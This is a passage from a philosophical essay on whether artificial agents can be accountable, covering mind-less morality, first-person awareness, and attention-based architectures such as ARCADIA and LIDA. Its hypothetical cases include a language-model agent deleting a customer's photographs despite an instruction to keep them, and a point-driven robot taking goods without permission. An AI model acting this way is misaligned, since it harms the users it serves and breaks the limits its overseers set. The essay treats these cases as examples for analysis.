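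The criminal law punishes some people for risks they didn't notice. The American Model Penal Code, which many US states have drawn on, recognises four levels of fault: acting purposely, knowingly, recklessly or negligently. A reckless person is aware of a serious and unjustified risk and ignores it, while a negligent person is unaware of the risk but should have been aware. Serious offences usually require at least recklessness. King and Carruthers suggest a level between negligence and recklessness, where a person's knowledge of the risk becomes active but doesn't seem relevant enough to reach consciousness. They also agree that awareness often makes an act worse. Someone who carefully works out the most hurtful thing to say deserves more blame than someone who blurts out the same words after a bad day.

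So awareness affects how much blame a person deserves even when blame doesn't require it. But all these arguments concern people who are capable of awareness and were unaware of something at the time.

### "Mind-less morality"

Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders do without that capacity altogether. Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, propose that something can be a moral agent without having free will, mental states or responsibility. They call this "mind-less morality". To be an agent, a system has to meet three criteria:

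- **Interactivity:** it responds to its surroundings by changing its state.
- **Autonomy:** it can also change its state without any outside stimulus.
- **Adaptability:** it can change the rules by which it changes its state, so it can learn from experience.

Very simple things can pass this test. *The Ethics of Information* (Floridi, 2013) gives the example of Menace, a noughts-and-crosses player that Donald Michie built from matchboxes in the early 1960s. Each of the 304 positions in which Menace might have to move has its own box, and the coloured beads in the box stand for possible moves. The operator draws a bead at random and makes that move. If Menace loses, the operator removes the bead for each move it played. After a draw, the operator replaces each of those beads with two, and after a win, with four. Over many games the losing moves disappear, until Menace can no longer lose.

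Whether Menace is an agent depends on what Floridi calls the "level of abstraction". Someone who watches only a series of games sees a player that learns, so at that level Menace is an agent. It is not an agent at the level of someone who also watches the beads, because that person sees them added and removed by a fixed rule.

Floridi counts an agent as a moral agent if its actions can cause moral good or evil. He imagines watching two agents, a human and a program, in a hospital through a security camera. Both monitor patients, make flexible decisions and learn from past treatments, and the observer can't tell which is the human. One agent kills a patient and the other cures one. Floridi concludes that both are moral agents.

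He then distinguishes accountability from responsibility, two terms that most people use together. An agent is *accountable* for something good or bad if it is the source of it. To be *responsible* as well, it must have had the relevant intentions or other mental states. Oedipus was accountable for killing his father but not responsible, since he didn't know who the man was and had tried to avoid doing it. Floridi agrees that it would be ridiculous to praise or blame a program. People should re-engineer a harmful program, just as they build higher banks along a river that floods, and neither is a punishment.

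On this definition, Kenneth Parks was accountable for killing his mother-in-law, because he was the source of her death. Bello and Bridewell say that he was not accountable, but they mean that others cannot properly hold him to account. Floridi and Sanders mean that the harm came from him, so the two positions do not really conflict. Brey (2014) notes that definitions of a moral agent tend to include being responsible for one's actions and accountable for their consequences. Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020), in *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, describe Floridi and Sanders as proposing to change the description of a moral agent. Floridi reserves praise and blame for responsibility. Because Floridi and Sanders have given "accountable" a new meaning, they have not shown that a machine without awareness can be accountable in the ordinary sense.

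The new meaning is useful because it lets engineers identify a harmful program and correct it without first finding out who was at fault. That may take years, since large teams write software, often from components of uncertain origin. But Deborah Johnson objects, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that treating programs as moral agents distracts attention from the people who make and use them. The new meaning also leaves open who should make amends. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008), a reply to Floridi and Sanders, argues that an agent that follows a fixed table it can't modify is not a moral agent, and that its designer is fully responsible for what it does.

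In *Faultless responsibility*, Floridi later extended responsibility itself in a similar direction. When many people and programs each do something harmless but together cause harm, he proposes that everyone and everything that contributed should by default bear full responsibility, whatever their intentions. He takes this partly from strict liability, the legal rule under which a company may have to pay for damage its product causes even if it did nothing wrong. Strict liability is a sensible way to decide who pays, but it doesn't show that the company deserves resentment.

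Using levels of abstraction to decide who is accountable in the ordinary sense also makes accountability depend on the observer. Menace stops being an agent when the observer looks at the beads, but whether someone deserves blame can't depend on how closely others look. Floridi would answer that people choose a level for a purpose, and that some levels suit it better than others. A level suited to assigning blame, however, would have to show whether the agent could take the morally important facts into account, and his three criteria leave that out. The hospital program might learn from thousands of cases to adjust a drip perfectly without being able to register that it is treating a person.

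### A lapse and a missing capacity

Randy's case requires a change to the definition of usable information. An agent can have such information even when ordinary cues fail to bring it to mind on a particular occasion, provided that they normally would and nothing was stopping them. Randy and Parks both failed to use something they knew, but sleep had disabled Parks's capacity to use it, while Randy's was intact.

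Faye is different again, and so is the self-driving car that logs a cyclist where its planner can't read it:

| Agent and fact | Has the information | Can normally use such information | Could use it at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randy: he promised to buy bourbon | Yes | Yes | Plausibly, though he didn't |
| Faye: the next customer wins a prize | No | Yes | No |
| Parks: he must not hurt his wife's parents | Yes, in memory | Yes | Apparently not |
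| Car: there is a cyclist ahead | Only in its log | No | No |

Of the four, only Randy is a good candidate for blame. Like him, the car has the relevant information and fails to act on it, but it has no capacity that it could have used better. Any blame for hitting the cyclist belongs to the people who built the car that way or put it on the road, if they knew or should have known about the fault.

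A machine could be in Randy's position, however. Suppose a care robot has brought a patient her pills on time for 200 days by checking its other tasks against her prescriptions. On day 201, its scheduler scores the pills too low, and it finishes the laundry instead. Murray and Vargas allow that an agent built completely differently from a human could be vigilant, and this robot seems to have something like vigilance that failed once. If so, its unawareness of the missed pills would not excuse it, just as Randy's unawareness does not excuse him. It might still not be accountable, for instance because it can't understand why the patient's health matters.

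It is also unclear how often a capacity has to work before a failure counts as a lapse. Murray and Vargas say that when someone fails to meet a reasonable demand, others can either blame him or expect less of him. If Randy forgot half of what he promised, Al would have good reason to buy the bourbon himself. If a robot missed half the pills, the nurses would have to take over the job, and they would have good reason to doubt that the robot had ever been able to keep track of the pills.

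## What the agent must be aware of, including itself

A care robot may have information about thousands of things, from a patient's prescriptions to the position of every chair on the ward, and most of it has nothing to do with whether the robot could be to blame for a missed dose. Sebastián (2021), in *First-person representations and responsible agency in AI*, reports general agreement that a responsible agent has to be aware of four things, or at least in a position to become aware of them:

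1. the act it is performing,
2. the act's moral valence, meaning whether it is good or bad, permissible or wrong,
3. the act's consequences, and
4. the alternatives open to it.

The agent has to be aware of the act under a suitable description, as Levy also requires. It needs only a general idea of the consequences that a reasonable person would have foreseen. Someone who drops bricks from a bridge has to know that they could hurt people, but not that one will break a particular cyclist's collarbone. An agent has to know of only one permissible alternative to be responsible for a wrong act, and of none to be responsible for a good one. The second item may be too strict for praise, since Huckleberry Finn seems praiseworthy for protecting Jim even though he thought he was doing wrong.

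Sebastián thinks the last three items are no problem for machines. Programs already compare courses of action and predict their results, and he thinks they do this much better than people when choosing which shares to buy or sell. To represent moral valence, a program needs only a function that takes an action and its circumstances and returns a verdict such as "permissible" or "wrong". It might return "permissible" for giving a patient a sedative that her doctor prescribed, and "wrong" for giving her one to keep her quiet. The program can learn from feedback to correct its verdicts.

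Sebastián seems right about consequences and alternatives, but he is too quick about moral valence. A program could label an act "wrong" without the label affecting what it chooses. Engineers can fix that by making the label count against the act. A harder objection, which Sebastián considers later, is that a machine might sort acts correctly without understanding what makes the wrong ones wrong. He replies that philosophers have modelled moral meaning on linguistic meaning, and that the language model GPT-3 could already hold an intelligible conversation. But a program that talks sensibly about promises may still ignore them when it acts.

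### Marta and the missing "I"

The first item is the difficult one because it requires an agent to be aware of the act as its own. Sebastián borrows an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. If someone asks a woman why she is ringing a bell and she answers that she didn't know she was ringing it, she isn't ringing it intentionally.

A story by the philosopher John Perry shows what such awareness adds. A shopper follows a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the customer with the torn bag to tell him about the mess. The trail gets thicker with every lap, until he realises that the bag is in his own trolley. He believed all along that the shopper with the torn bag was making a mess, but he stops only when he thinks "I am making a mess". Philosophers call such a thought a first-person, or *de se*, representation, from the Latin for "of oneself". It represents the thinker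 as himself, and on the usual view no name or description can replace it.

In Sebastián's own example, set in the COVID-19 pandemic, people take a substance that changes the colour of the nose if they are infected. Marta takes it and looks in the mirror, but a trick of the light keeps her from seeing that her nose has changed colour. She believes that infected people should stay at home, but she doesn't realise she is infected, so she sets off for the cinema. A neighbour shouts, "Marta is going to the cinema with COVID-19". Marta believes this but doesn't realise that she is the Marta in question. Sebastián concludes that she isn't responsible for going out infected, because she doesn't know that *she* is doing so.

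The story works only if Marta has some reason to think the neighbour means another Marta. Most people who heard their own name at that moment would at least wonder, and if she didn't check, we could blame her for carelessness. But if her mistake is reasonable, it excuses her.

Marta's case is compatible with the view that accountability depends on usable information. She knows that Marta is infected and that infected people should stay at home, but she can't apply this norm to what she is doing because she has no information connecting the name "Marta" with herself. She therefore lacks usable information about her own act, and that is enough to excuse her.

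### Two robots that know everything else

Sebastián argues that giving a machine more facts, even facts about itself, can't solve the problem. He adapts his argument from the philosopher David Lewis and illustrates it with two robots from *Star Wars*.

He starts from the idea that information rules out possibilities. If a robot learns that a sofa is in the left corner of a room, it can rule out a chair there, but it can't rule out anything in the right corner. Suppose that C3PO and R2D2 share an environment in which C3PO names events aloud and R2D2 only beeps. Both robots have ruled out every possible environment except the real one. Each knows that C3PO is speaking and R2D2 is beeping, yet neither can work out from this which robot it is. C3PO doesn't know the fact it would express by saying "I am C3PO", because that fact doesn't follow from any of the impersonal facts it knows.

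Suppose engineers now add a variable called SELF to each robot's memory, and set it to "C3PO" in one and "R2D2" in the other. Both robots know every impersonal fact about their environment, so both know what each memory contains. But C3PO still doesn't know which memory is its own. Another name or tag would only add another impersonal fact. If the SELF variable helps, it must be because of how the rest of the program uses it.

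Sebastián predicts that a human with the same knowledge would have no trouble telling who she was, because she would also have her conscious experience. He adds that this doesn't prove experience is necessary. Her experience gives her information from a particular place, since she sees the room from one corner and hears one voice whenever she moves her lips. A robot with a camera and a microphone also receives signals from a particular place. C3PO and R2D2 can't tell who they are because in the example they have only impersonal facts, and no real robot is in that position.

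### Consciousness or function

Some philosophers, including Manuel García-Carpintero, Christopher Peacocke and François Recanati, explain first-person representation by conscious experience. If they are right, a machine would need feeling to know that an act was its own, which would restore the phenomenal requirement on different grounds. Sebastián objects that this explains something mysterious by something more mysterious. That is a reason to look for another explanation, but it doesn't show that this one is false. People correctly explained family resemblance by heredity long before anyone understood how heredity worked.

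The alternative is to explain first-person representation by what it does. In earlier work, Sebastián based its simplest forms on self-maintenance. Living things act to preserve the conditions they need to live, and he holds that some of their states represent the organism itself because of their role in keeping it alive. An animal's hunger, for instance, leads that animal to eat, and it doesn't first have to work out which animal is hungry. Sebastián sees no reason in principle why a machine couldn't maintain itself too.

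Self-maintenance may explain how animals came to represent themselves, but it is less clear that self-representation requires it. Engineers might build a bomb-disposal robot with no tendency to preserve itself. The robot would still need to register that it, not the robot beside it, was about to cut the wire.

*Artificial Intelligence Systems, Responsibility and Agential Self-Awareness* (Farina, 2022) builds on Sebastián's argument. Farina imagines Eva, who throws a cricket ball through a shop window without being aware that she is the one throwing it. If someone asked Eva why she threw the ball, she would say that she didn't. Farina argues that an agent can't be aware of itself as the author of an act unless it has a "minimal self", which she describes as a sense that its experiences are its own. Having a minimal self doesn't require the agent to reflect on its experiences, but she concedes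 that it seems to require the ability to sense, so the issue depends on whether machines can have phenomenal consciousness.

Farina cites as support an artificial stingray that Harvard scientists built partly from living tissue in 2016 and that could swim after a light. But following a light is poor evidence of a sense of self. "Sense of ownership" is also ambiguous, since a control program could distinguish the arm it moves from other arms in view without feeling anything.

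### Acting without an "I"

The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever deny that action requires first-person representation. Their main example is François, who ducks under a table to avoid a bullet. The usual explanation is that he believes "I am about to be shot" and wants not to be. In *Action Without the First Person Perspective* (2017), Cappelen and Dever say it can be enough that he believes that François is about to be shot and that François will be safe if François ducks, and wants François not to be shot.

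They also describe how to build a robot, Robbie, that acts in this way:

1. Robbie has some basic movements, which electric currents trigger directly.
2. He builds a map of his surroundings from his sensors and satellite signals. The map includes Robbie himself, as one more object with the tag "R".
3. To put a book on a table, he finds the book nearest to R, triggers movements that close the gap between R and the book, and moves the book.
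4. He also has goals, in the form of maps of how the world should be, and can start acting on them without a command.

Cappelen and Dever claim that Robbie acts without knowing, in any sense, which object he is. They accuse their opponents of assuming that an agent has to represent everything its success depends on. A baseball player running to catch a ball has to keep a certain rate of change constant, but he doesn't need beliefs about rates of change.

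The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scepticism About Essential Indexicality & Agency* describes the debate that followed. José Luis Bermúdez objects that someone could have all of François's impersonal beliefs and desires and still not duck, because he believes he isn't François. Stephan Torre and others ask why Anais, who has the same beliefs and desire, runs for help instead. Cappelen and Dever can answer that the action *François ducks* is available to François but not to her. Torre replies that even if Anais had a magical power to perform that action, she wouldn't use it unless she knew she had it.

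Ruth Millikan's idea of an "active self-name" offers a way around Bermúdez's objection. An active self-name is a name a person uses in thought for someone whose behaviour she knows how to control directly when she thinks of them by that name. If "François" works like this in François's mind, he can't coherently doubt that he is François. Millikan denies that such a name is first-personal in the special sense, since it always refers to the same person, whereas "I" refers to whoever is speaking.

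Robbie's tag "R" seems to be an active self-name. If his map shows that R's arm is about to hit a child, and one of his norms is that R must not hit people, his program can use this information to stop the arm because it connects "R" to the arm's controls. The name "Marta" had no such connection to what Marta was doing. For accountability, whether the tag has this connection matters more than whether we call it a first-person representation.

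The connection can also break. A technician might relabel a warehouse robot as unit 12 but forget to update the fleet's directory, which still lists it as unit 7. The robot has a norm against blocking exits, but when it receives the message "Unit 7 is blocking the fire exit", it would wait for unit 7 to move. It would have the same excuse as Marta. A better robot would compare unit 7's reported position with its own and discover the mistake.

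Sebastián speculates that doubt about machines' first-person awareness is the main reason people resist treating them as moral agents. He adds that if Cappelen and Dever are right, this resistance has no good justification. The second claim goes too far. People may also resist because machines can't suffer or don't care about anyone. Cappelen and Dever's argument is also about action, which is much easier to achieve than accountability, and they count the company Apple as an agent too.

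### Knowing whose arm it is

Bello and Bridewell admitted in 2017 that they had no account of this part of agency. They imagined a student raising her hand in class while other students raise theirs, and asked how she knows that the raised arm is hers and that she raised it. She could know the first without the second. A bus passenger whose arm flies up when the driver brakes knows that the arm is hers but also that she didn't raise it.

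A robot could probably acquire both kinds of information without feeling anything. Sensors in its joints would register that an arm had gone up, and a record of its commands would show whether it had ordered the movement. If it hadn't, it could conclude that something else had moved the arm. This doesn't explain how the student knows, but it suggests that the gap in Bello and Bridewell's account is no reason to give up on an informational answer.

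In *Moral Agency, Moral Responsibility, and Artefacts* (2012), Joel Parthemore and Blay Whitby require much more of a moral agent. It must be alive, have a body, and have an explicit concept of "self-as-myself, as an intentional and distinctively cognitive entity". An implicit concept of self may be enough for simpler creatures, but they argue that nobody can hold an agent responsible unless it understands that it, rather than someone else, could be responsible. The agent must also be able to recognise itself in a "mental mirror". They regard concepts and consciousness as two aspects of the same thing, so in their view no unconscious machine could have this concept of self.

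Sebastián answers that Marta could know that Marta is an intentional and cognitive entity without knowing that she is Marta. The mirror doesn't help either, since people sometimes fail to recognise themselves in real mirrors. These are fair criticisms of the definition, but Parthemore and Whitby have noticed something that Robbie lacks. His tag lets him control what R does now. To answer for an act, he would also have to treat "R did this yesterday" as a reason to explain himself, apologise or make amends. In Sophocles' play, Oedipus curses the former king's killer without realising that he is the killer, and he can't begin to answer for the killing until he finds out.

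An agent can be blameworthy without being able to do this later. Sebastián points out that someone can be responsible for an act even if she ceases to exist immediately afterwards. A robot that erased its records every night might therefore be to blame for what it did on Monday, just as the robber who loses his memory is, but on Tuesday it would be unable to explain why it had done it.

The informational answer must therefore add that an accountable agent needs information that identifies its act as its own, so that its norms can apply to what it is doing. The cases of Marta and the two robots do not show that this requires feeling, but the argument that information is enough would fail if first-person representation turned out to depend on experience. It is also unclear whether today's systems meet even the functional version of the requirement. Ward's *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*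 makes self-awareness a condition of being a person and finds the evidence about language models "surprisingly inconclusive".

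## A design for accountable agents built on attention

Bello and Bridewell think engineers could build the informational component of awareness by giving a machine control over its own attention. In their account, attention influences which information an agent reasons with at a given moment. An agent that controls its attention can consider a norm and a planned action together before acting, then protect its decision from distraction.

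### Thermostats, deer and people

Bello and Bridewell distinguish three levels of control, which they label control0, control1 and control2 and loosely associate with thermostats, deer and people.

A thermostat's designers decide in advance what it registers and how it responds. Cruise control and autopilots work the same way, and Bello and Bridewell say that nearly all AI systems that act in the world do too, including many that learn. If two responses conflict, a fixed ranking or a coin flip determines which one occurs. Bello and Bridewell deny that such a system selects its actions, because its rules determine them.

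A deer can also represent what might happen, not just what is happening, so she can cope when her existing preferences don't settle what to do. For example, thirst may draw her to a stream while the smell of a bear drives her towards the forest. Whether she drinks or runs depends partly on how far away safety is and on what catches her attention. A chess program that looks several moves ahead also represents what might happen, so it seems to reach the deer's level. Nobody would blame the program for its moves, so an agent at this level is still far from accountable.

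People have explicit norms and can commit themselves to a choice. A machine at the thermostat's level that is built to minimise costs can't do anything else. A person can treat "keep costs down" as something she ought to do, which lets her compare it with other norms and set it aside. She might set it aside when she doesn't know what her options would cost but knows quite well what good each would do.

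Bello and Bridewell emphasise explicit norms because people can offer them as reasons and argue about them when they blame one another. They accept that norms can also guide people unconsciously. This matters because a woman who shares her lunch with a hungry colleague without thinking about it deserves some credit.

### The hungry man and the sandwich

A hungry man who has forgotten his wallet sees a sandwich on a shop counter. He might eat it without much thought, or remember that stealing is wrong and walk away. He might also decide to break or reinterpret his moral code and take it.

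"Do not steal" doesn't mention sandwiches, so he has to connect the norm with the thing in front of him. Bello and Bridewell list some questions he would have to answer. Put in order, with the information each one requires, his reasoning might look like this:

| Step | Question | What must be available to him |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What could I do? | Taking the sandwich, as an option he hasn't yet acted on |
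| 2 | Is there a norm about this? | The norm against stealing, recalled from memory |
| 3 | Does it cover this sandwich? | That food can be property, and that this sandwich belongs to the shop |
| 4 | Do I have permission? | Whether anyone has offered it to him, and what shops usually allow |
| 5 | What would happen? | That he would stop being hungry and the shop would lose the price of a sandwich |
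| 6 | Is there another way? | That buying gives permission, and that he could also ask or negotiate |

The last step may lead him to offer to pay tomorrow, which would let him eat without stealing. He may still face a conflict between "do not steal" and "do not starve" if the shopkeeper refuses. Bello and Bridewell suggest that an agent could rank conflicting norms by their source, for instance by putting a religious commandment above a workplace rule.

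The man knowingly breaks the norm if he has concluded that taking the sandwich would be stealing, could still leave it, and takes it anyway. Someone who mistakes it for a free sample hasn't reached that conclusion, and has an excuse if the mistake is reasonable. Someone who eats it absent-mindedly may have no excuse, since the norm would usually have come to mind.

It is less clear when a machine would knowingly break a norm. Suppose a robot loses ten points for taking goods without permission and gains twelve for recharging. Whenever its battery is low, it takes a fresh one from a shop shelf. Bello and Bridewell could say that it hasn't broken any norm of its own, because the only principle it follows is to maximise points. But a robot with explicit norms also needs a way to settle conflicts between them. If it uses a fixed ranking, its highest-level decisions work much like a thermostat's.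 Adding a norm about how to rank the others only moves the problem up a level.

This problem is probably not fatal, because human brains must also settle conflicts by processes that nobody chose. The hungry man differs from the robot because more considerations can change what he does. If he learns that the sandwich is for a diabetic customer who is about to faint, he can take that into account, but the robot can't because its points don't cover it. Explicit norms are valuable mainly because they let an agent respond to reasons its designers didn't list.

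### What attention has to do

Working through the sandwich problem takes sustained attention, and Bello and Bridewell set six requirements for it. Attention must:

1. be limited and selective,
2. be able to turn inward, to thoughts and memories, or outward, to the world,
3. respond both to events that capture it and to the agent's intentions,
4. favour the processing of some information over the rest,
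5. help to integrate different kinds of information, and
6. help to make information consciously accessible.

They argue that a system that meets all six requirements has a rich capacity for attention, but this doesn't show that an accountable agent needs all six. For example, limited attention may be a human handicap that a delivery robot in a small, simple world could do without. The requirement about conscious access has a different problem. The design is supposed to explain conscious access, and stating that attention helps to provide it doesn't explain how.

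Bello and Bridewell use the list to explain why Soar, the program for building AI agents, falls short. When a Soar agent is undecided, it simulates its options. Bello and Bridewell count this as attention that is selective, can turn inward and can respond to an interruption, which puts Soar at the deer's level. But they deny that Soar agents are aware of any information, so they conclude that Soar fails the requirement about conscious access.

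They object more convincingly that agents at this level shift their attention only by accident. Nothing such an agent learns can change its procedure for reasoning and choosing. They illustrate the problem with a woman who has resolved to eat healthily. She stops at the nearest café, notices she is hungry, and buys a donut because the café has nothing else she can eat. If she had thought about her resolution earlier, she could have gone elsewhere or set herself the goal of not buying donuts. To do that, she needs to know how seeing food affects what she wants and how a goal can redirect her attention. A programmer could presumably write a Soar agent that avoids cafés, so the objection applies to what Soar provides by itself.

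Bello and Bridewell conclude that full control depends on three elements:

- The agent's information falls into sets that separate potentially conscious content from unconscious content.
- An attention mechanism influences which content is consciously available.
- Explicit knowledge about control can influence the attention mechanism.

In the shop, the smell of the sandwich captures the man's attention. The norm against stealing is in his memory, where it is potentially conscious. If he also knows that he should check who owns something before taking it, this knowledge can turn his attention to the norm in time.

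### What ARCADIA has done

Bello and Bridewell say that their own system, ARCADIA, meets the six requirements for attention and has all three elements of control. Bridewell and Bello (2015), in *Incremental Object Perception in an Attention-Driven Cognitive Architecture*, describe its three parts. *Components* do specialised work, such as finding outlines in a picture, and the rest of the system can't inspect how they do it. They put their results in a shared store called *accessible content*. One item from this store is the *focus of attention*. The arrangement resembles global workspace theory, and each cycle goes as follows:

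1. ARCADIA broadcasts the focus to all the components.
2. The components do their work, using the focus, the rest of accessible content, or input from a camera.
3. They report their results in a common format.
4. ARCADIA uses a priority list to choose one result as the next focus, and the results become the new accessible content.

The system then discards the old content, so it remembers something only if a memory component reports it again in every cycle.

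In the 2015 paper, ARCADIA showed change blindness, the human tendency to miss a change during a brief interruption. It watched two coloured balls and had attended to only one when a blank screen covered both. Behind the screen, the other ball changed from red to green. ARCADIA didn't report the change, because it had stored no representation of the red ball to compare with the green one. It then attended to the green ball, and when that ball turned red again behind a second blank screen, ARCADIA reported the change.

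Bridewell and Bello (2016), in *Inattentional Blindness in a Coupled Perceptual–Cognitive System*, modelled a better-known failure. In experiments by the psychologists Mack and Rock, people saw a cross for 200 milliseconds and had to say which of its lines was longer. On the third trial, a black square appeared beside the cross, and about 25% of people failed to see it. Almost everyone saw it on the ninth trial, when their only task was to look for other objects.

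Bridewell and Bello gave ARCADIA a video with one frame every 25 milliseconds, so it had eight cycles in which to deal with the cross and the square. They added a component that could discourage attention to the edges of the screen during the comparison. What ARCADIA attended to depended on how they set this component:

| Setting | Cycles 2–3 | Cycles 4–5 | Cycles 6–7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Square | Cross | Compares the lines and stores the answer |
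| On, stops soon after the comparison | Cross | Compares the lines and stores the answer | Square |
| On, slow to stop | Cross | Compares the lines and stores the answer | Cross again |

ARCADIA missed the square only with the slow setting. This result suggests a plausible explanation for why people miss it, but isn't strong evidence for that explanation, because the researchers chose the settings. They also left out whatever leads people to stop looking elsewhere during the first two trials.

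The model shows that a machine with limited attention can miss something in plain view because it is attending to something else, so a designer who gives a machine this kind of attention also gives it new ways to fail. Randy made a similar mistake when he drove past the liquor store while thinking about his paper.

Neither demonstration includes a norm, a temptation or a choice that matters to anyone. The robot simulation by Bello and colleagues, in which a virus makes a robot attack the comrade it meant to help, did include an explicit obligation. It also let the robot represent its intentions as its own. But for simplicity, the simulation assumed that every agent perceives everything that happens, which left attention with nothing to do. These papers therefore demonstrate different parts of the design in different programs:

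| Part of the design | What the 2015 and 2016 papers show |
|---|---|
| Shared content kept separate from hidden processing | Running in ARCADIA |
| A focus of attention that changes with events and tasks | Running in ARCADIA |
| Knowledge that steers attention | Running in ARCADIA as a priority list and task settings that the researchers wrote |
| Explicit norms | Running in the robot simulation, without limits on attention |
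| Reasoning like the hungry man's | Not demonstrated |
| Keeping a commitment despite temptation | Not demonstrated |

The programs match the 2017 design least closely in the knowledge that steers attention. In the change-blindness model, ARCADIA's attention goes first to reported changes, then to new objects, then to places it might look next. The researchers wrote this list for the task, and the model cannot evaluate it. In 2017, Bello and Bridewell included fixed orderings among the principles that drive agents at the thermostat's level. ARCADIA's attention is more flexible than a thermostat's responses, but these demonstrations don't show an agent that can reason about where to direct its attention, as the woman on a diet could.

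### Commitment and intention

The 2017 article also left open how an action the agent is considering becomes an intention. Bello and Bridewell then worked on intentional action, the subject of a 2019 symposium paper with Kevin O'Neill that researchr lists as *Artificial Agency Requires Attention*. Bridewell's later *Taking the Intentional Stance Seriously, or “Intending” to Improve Cognitive Systems* describes what an artificial intention would have to do. It would store the result of deliberation and commit the agent to a future action, so that the agent could make other plans around it. It would also connect an abstract plan with particular movements, monitor progress, and take effect when the right occasion arose.

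A dieter can use the last of these functions by deciding in advance, "When I order dinner at the restaurant, I will skip dessert." She may forget this all day, but opening the menu can remind her of the decision. A machine could use the same method to keep a commitment without constantly attending to it.

Koi argues in *Attention and self-control* that self-control requires both deliberate top-down control and a bottom-up process that detects conflicts. If Koi is right, the dieter can use her knowledge of how to direct her attention only after something alerts her that the donut conflicts with her diet. ARCADIA seems well suited to adding such a process. Its change detector already searches accessible content for differences in colour, and a similar component could search for conflicts between planned actions and norms. But it could find a conflict only if both the action and the norm were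 in a form it could compare, so the programmers would still have to solve much of the sandwich problem.

Bridewell also says that researchers need not determine what awareness is to deal with cases where an agent does what it intended without knowing it. They might simply require that an agent can report which intentions it is carrying out at the time. In his example, Amelia means to give her old winter coat to charity, but doesn't know that her mother has already put it in the donation box. She searches for the coat, gives up, and takes the box to the donation centre. She has donated her coat, as she intended, but not intentionally, because she didn't know she was doing it.

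This requirement gives the right answer about Amelia, who would have denied that she was donating the coat. But it is easy to meet. Bridewell observes that AlphaGo, the program that beat Go champion Lee Sedol, can report what it is doing, because its move and its report of the move are the same thing. Yet AlphaGo can't use that report to reconsider the move. Reports are evidence of what an agent knows about its actions, but an accountable agent must also be able to use that knowledge to change what it does.

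Bridewell advises researchers to treat every successful model as inadequate. They should list what a mental state does, build a model that does those things, check that it works, and then ask what is still missing. This is a sensible policy for anyone who wants to call part of a program an "intention" or "conscious content".

### Moral decisions in LIDA

Bello and Bridewell derive their design from what accountability requires. In *A Conceptual and Computational Model of Moral Decision Making*, Wallach, Franklin and Allen instead start with LIDA, an existing model of human thinking in general, and ask how it could make moral decisions. LIDA extends IDA, a working program that found new postings for US sailors at the end of their tours of duty.

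LIDA is also a version of global workspace theory. In each cycle, it assembles a picture of its situation from what it senses and remembers. Small programs called attention codelets promote different parts of this picture, and LIDA broadcasts the winning part to the whole system. The broadcast activates templates for actions that suit the situation, and LIDA chooses one. A cycle takes about 300 milliseconds, but cycles overlap, so the model can complete five to ten per second. A quick moral response may need only one cycle, while a difficult decision needs many.

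Bello and Bridewell focus on explicit norms, whereas LIDA is meant to combine rules with feelings and habits. A feeling in LIDA is a node in memory with a positive or negative value that varies in strength. These values influence what the system attends to and what it does, so the sight of an unguarded sandwich might activate both hunger and shame before LIDA considered any rule. LIDA could therefore accommodate the woman who shares her lunch without thinking. But if LIDA left the sandwich alone only because a negative value outweighed a positive one, it would be at about the same level as the robot that counts points. It would need its rules and deliberation to treat stealing as something it ought not to do.

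Most of this design was still a plan. Wallach and colleagues say that some parts of LIDA were running and others had yet to be implemented. They had not yet designed the mechanism for learning what to attend to, which a moral agent would badly need. They call LIDA a computational model because they had designed most of it for implementation, and they admit that they would have to build and test it to find out whether it had enough moral judgment to be a moral agent.

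They are also careful about consciousness, presuming that what LIDA broadcasts is conscious "at least from a functional perspective". They think full moral agency probably requires functional consciousness, a sense of self and an understanding of other minds. The same caution should apply to LIDA's feelings. A node labelled "distress" can do some of what distress does, such as redirecting attention, but the label is not evidence that the system suffers.

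### Whether the store is conscious content

In their 2015 paper, Bridewell and Bello assume, "subject to revision", that accessible content corresponds to the informational contents of consciousness. A year later they describe it more cautiously, as content the system could inspect and report, and they set conscious awareness aside as a topic that "continues to elude computational modeling". They never claim that ARCADIA feels anything. It is harder to say whether accessible content deserves to be called conscious even in the informational sense.

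ARCADIA's results raise a problem for the view that everything in accessible content is conscious. When ARCADIA misses the black square, one of its components has already found the square's outline and put it in accessible content, which is the only way components can share results. On this view, then, ARCADIA was conscious of the square it failed to see. Bridewell and Bello could reply that it was conscious of a dark patch but not of an object, or that it saw the square and immediately forgot it, which they report is how the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe explains human inattentional blindness. They could also count only what has been in focus as conscious, but then consciousness would include much less than accessible content does.

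A shared store is also only as useful as the components that read it. Accountability plausibly requires that an agent can combine a fact with its norms and aims in time to change what it does. In the two demonstrations, accessible content lets ARCADIA compare lines, track balls and store answers. If a camera showed it a person in danger, the image would be in the store, but no component could start a rescue or connect the image with a duty to help. Calling what is in the store "conscious content" would hide this gap. "Accessible content" is a better name, as long as one also says which processes have access and what they can do.

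Programmers could still use ARCADIA to test the idea behind the design. They could add a norm against hurting people, a robot arm, and a component that can stop the arm when a planned movement conflicts with the norm. They could then run the program twice in the same situation, once as designed and once with the norm stored in memory but blocked from accessible content. The blocked version would resemble Kenneth Parks, who could find his way across the city but apparently couldn't use what he knew about right and wrong. If only the complete version stopped the arm, and did so even in situations the programmers hadn't prepared it for, accessible content would be serving the function that Bello and Bridewell assign to awareness.

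## Whether current AI systems have usable awareness of what they do

A language model is a neural network that takes in a text and continues it piece by piece. An agent built on a language model can also act, because the model can write commands that other software carries out. The software adds each result to the text, and the model continues from there. Suppose such an agent deletes a customer's holiday photographs after being told to keep all personal files. The instruction, the deletion command and the software's confirmation may be only a few lines apart in the text the model works from.

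Much of the information the agent needs about its act is therefore available for it to use. But a model also carries information in its activations, the numbers its layers compute from the text, and some of this information affects what the model does without appearing in anything it writes. So an agent might have full information about which files it is deleting but none about why it chose to delete them.

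Li, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *AI Awareness*, review research on four abilities: monitoring one's own thinking, knowing one's own identity and limits, understanding other people and social norms, and keeping track of one's situation. They see mounting evidence that current systems have these abilities to some degree, though results can depend on how a tester words a question, and the test material may have been in a model's training data. They also describe a self-driving car whose monitoring system reports errors but can't alter how the car drives. A model with excellent reports about itself would have the same limitation if the information behind them couldn't change what it did.

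### Norms in conversation and in action

Current chatbots can state the norms that apply to most everyday acts. A chatbot asked whether a hotel cleaner may read a guest's diary will answer no, explain why, and mention exceptions such as an emergency.

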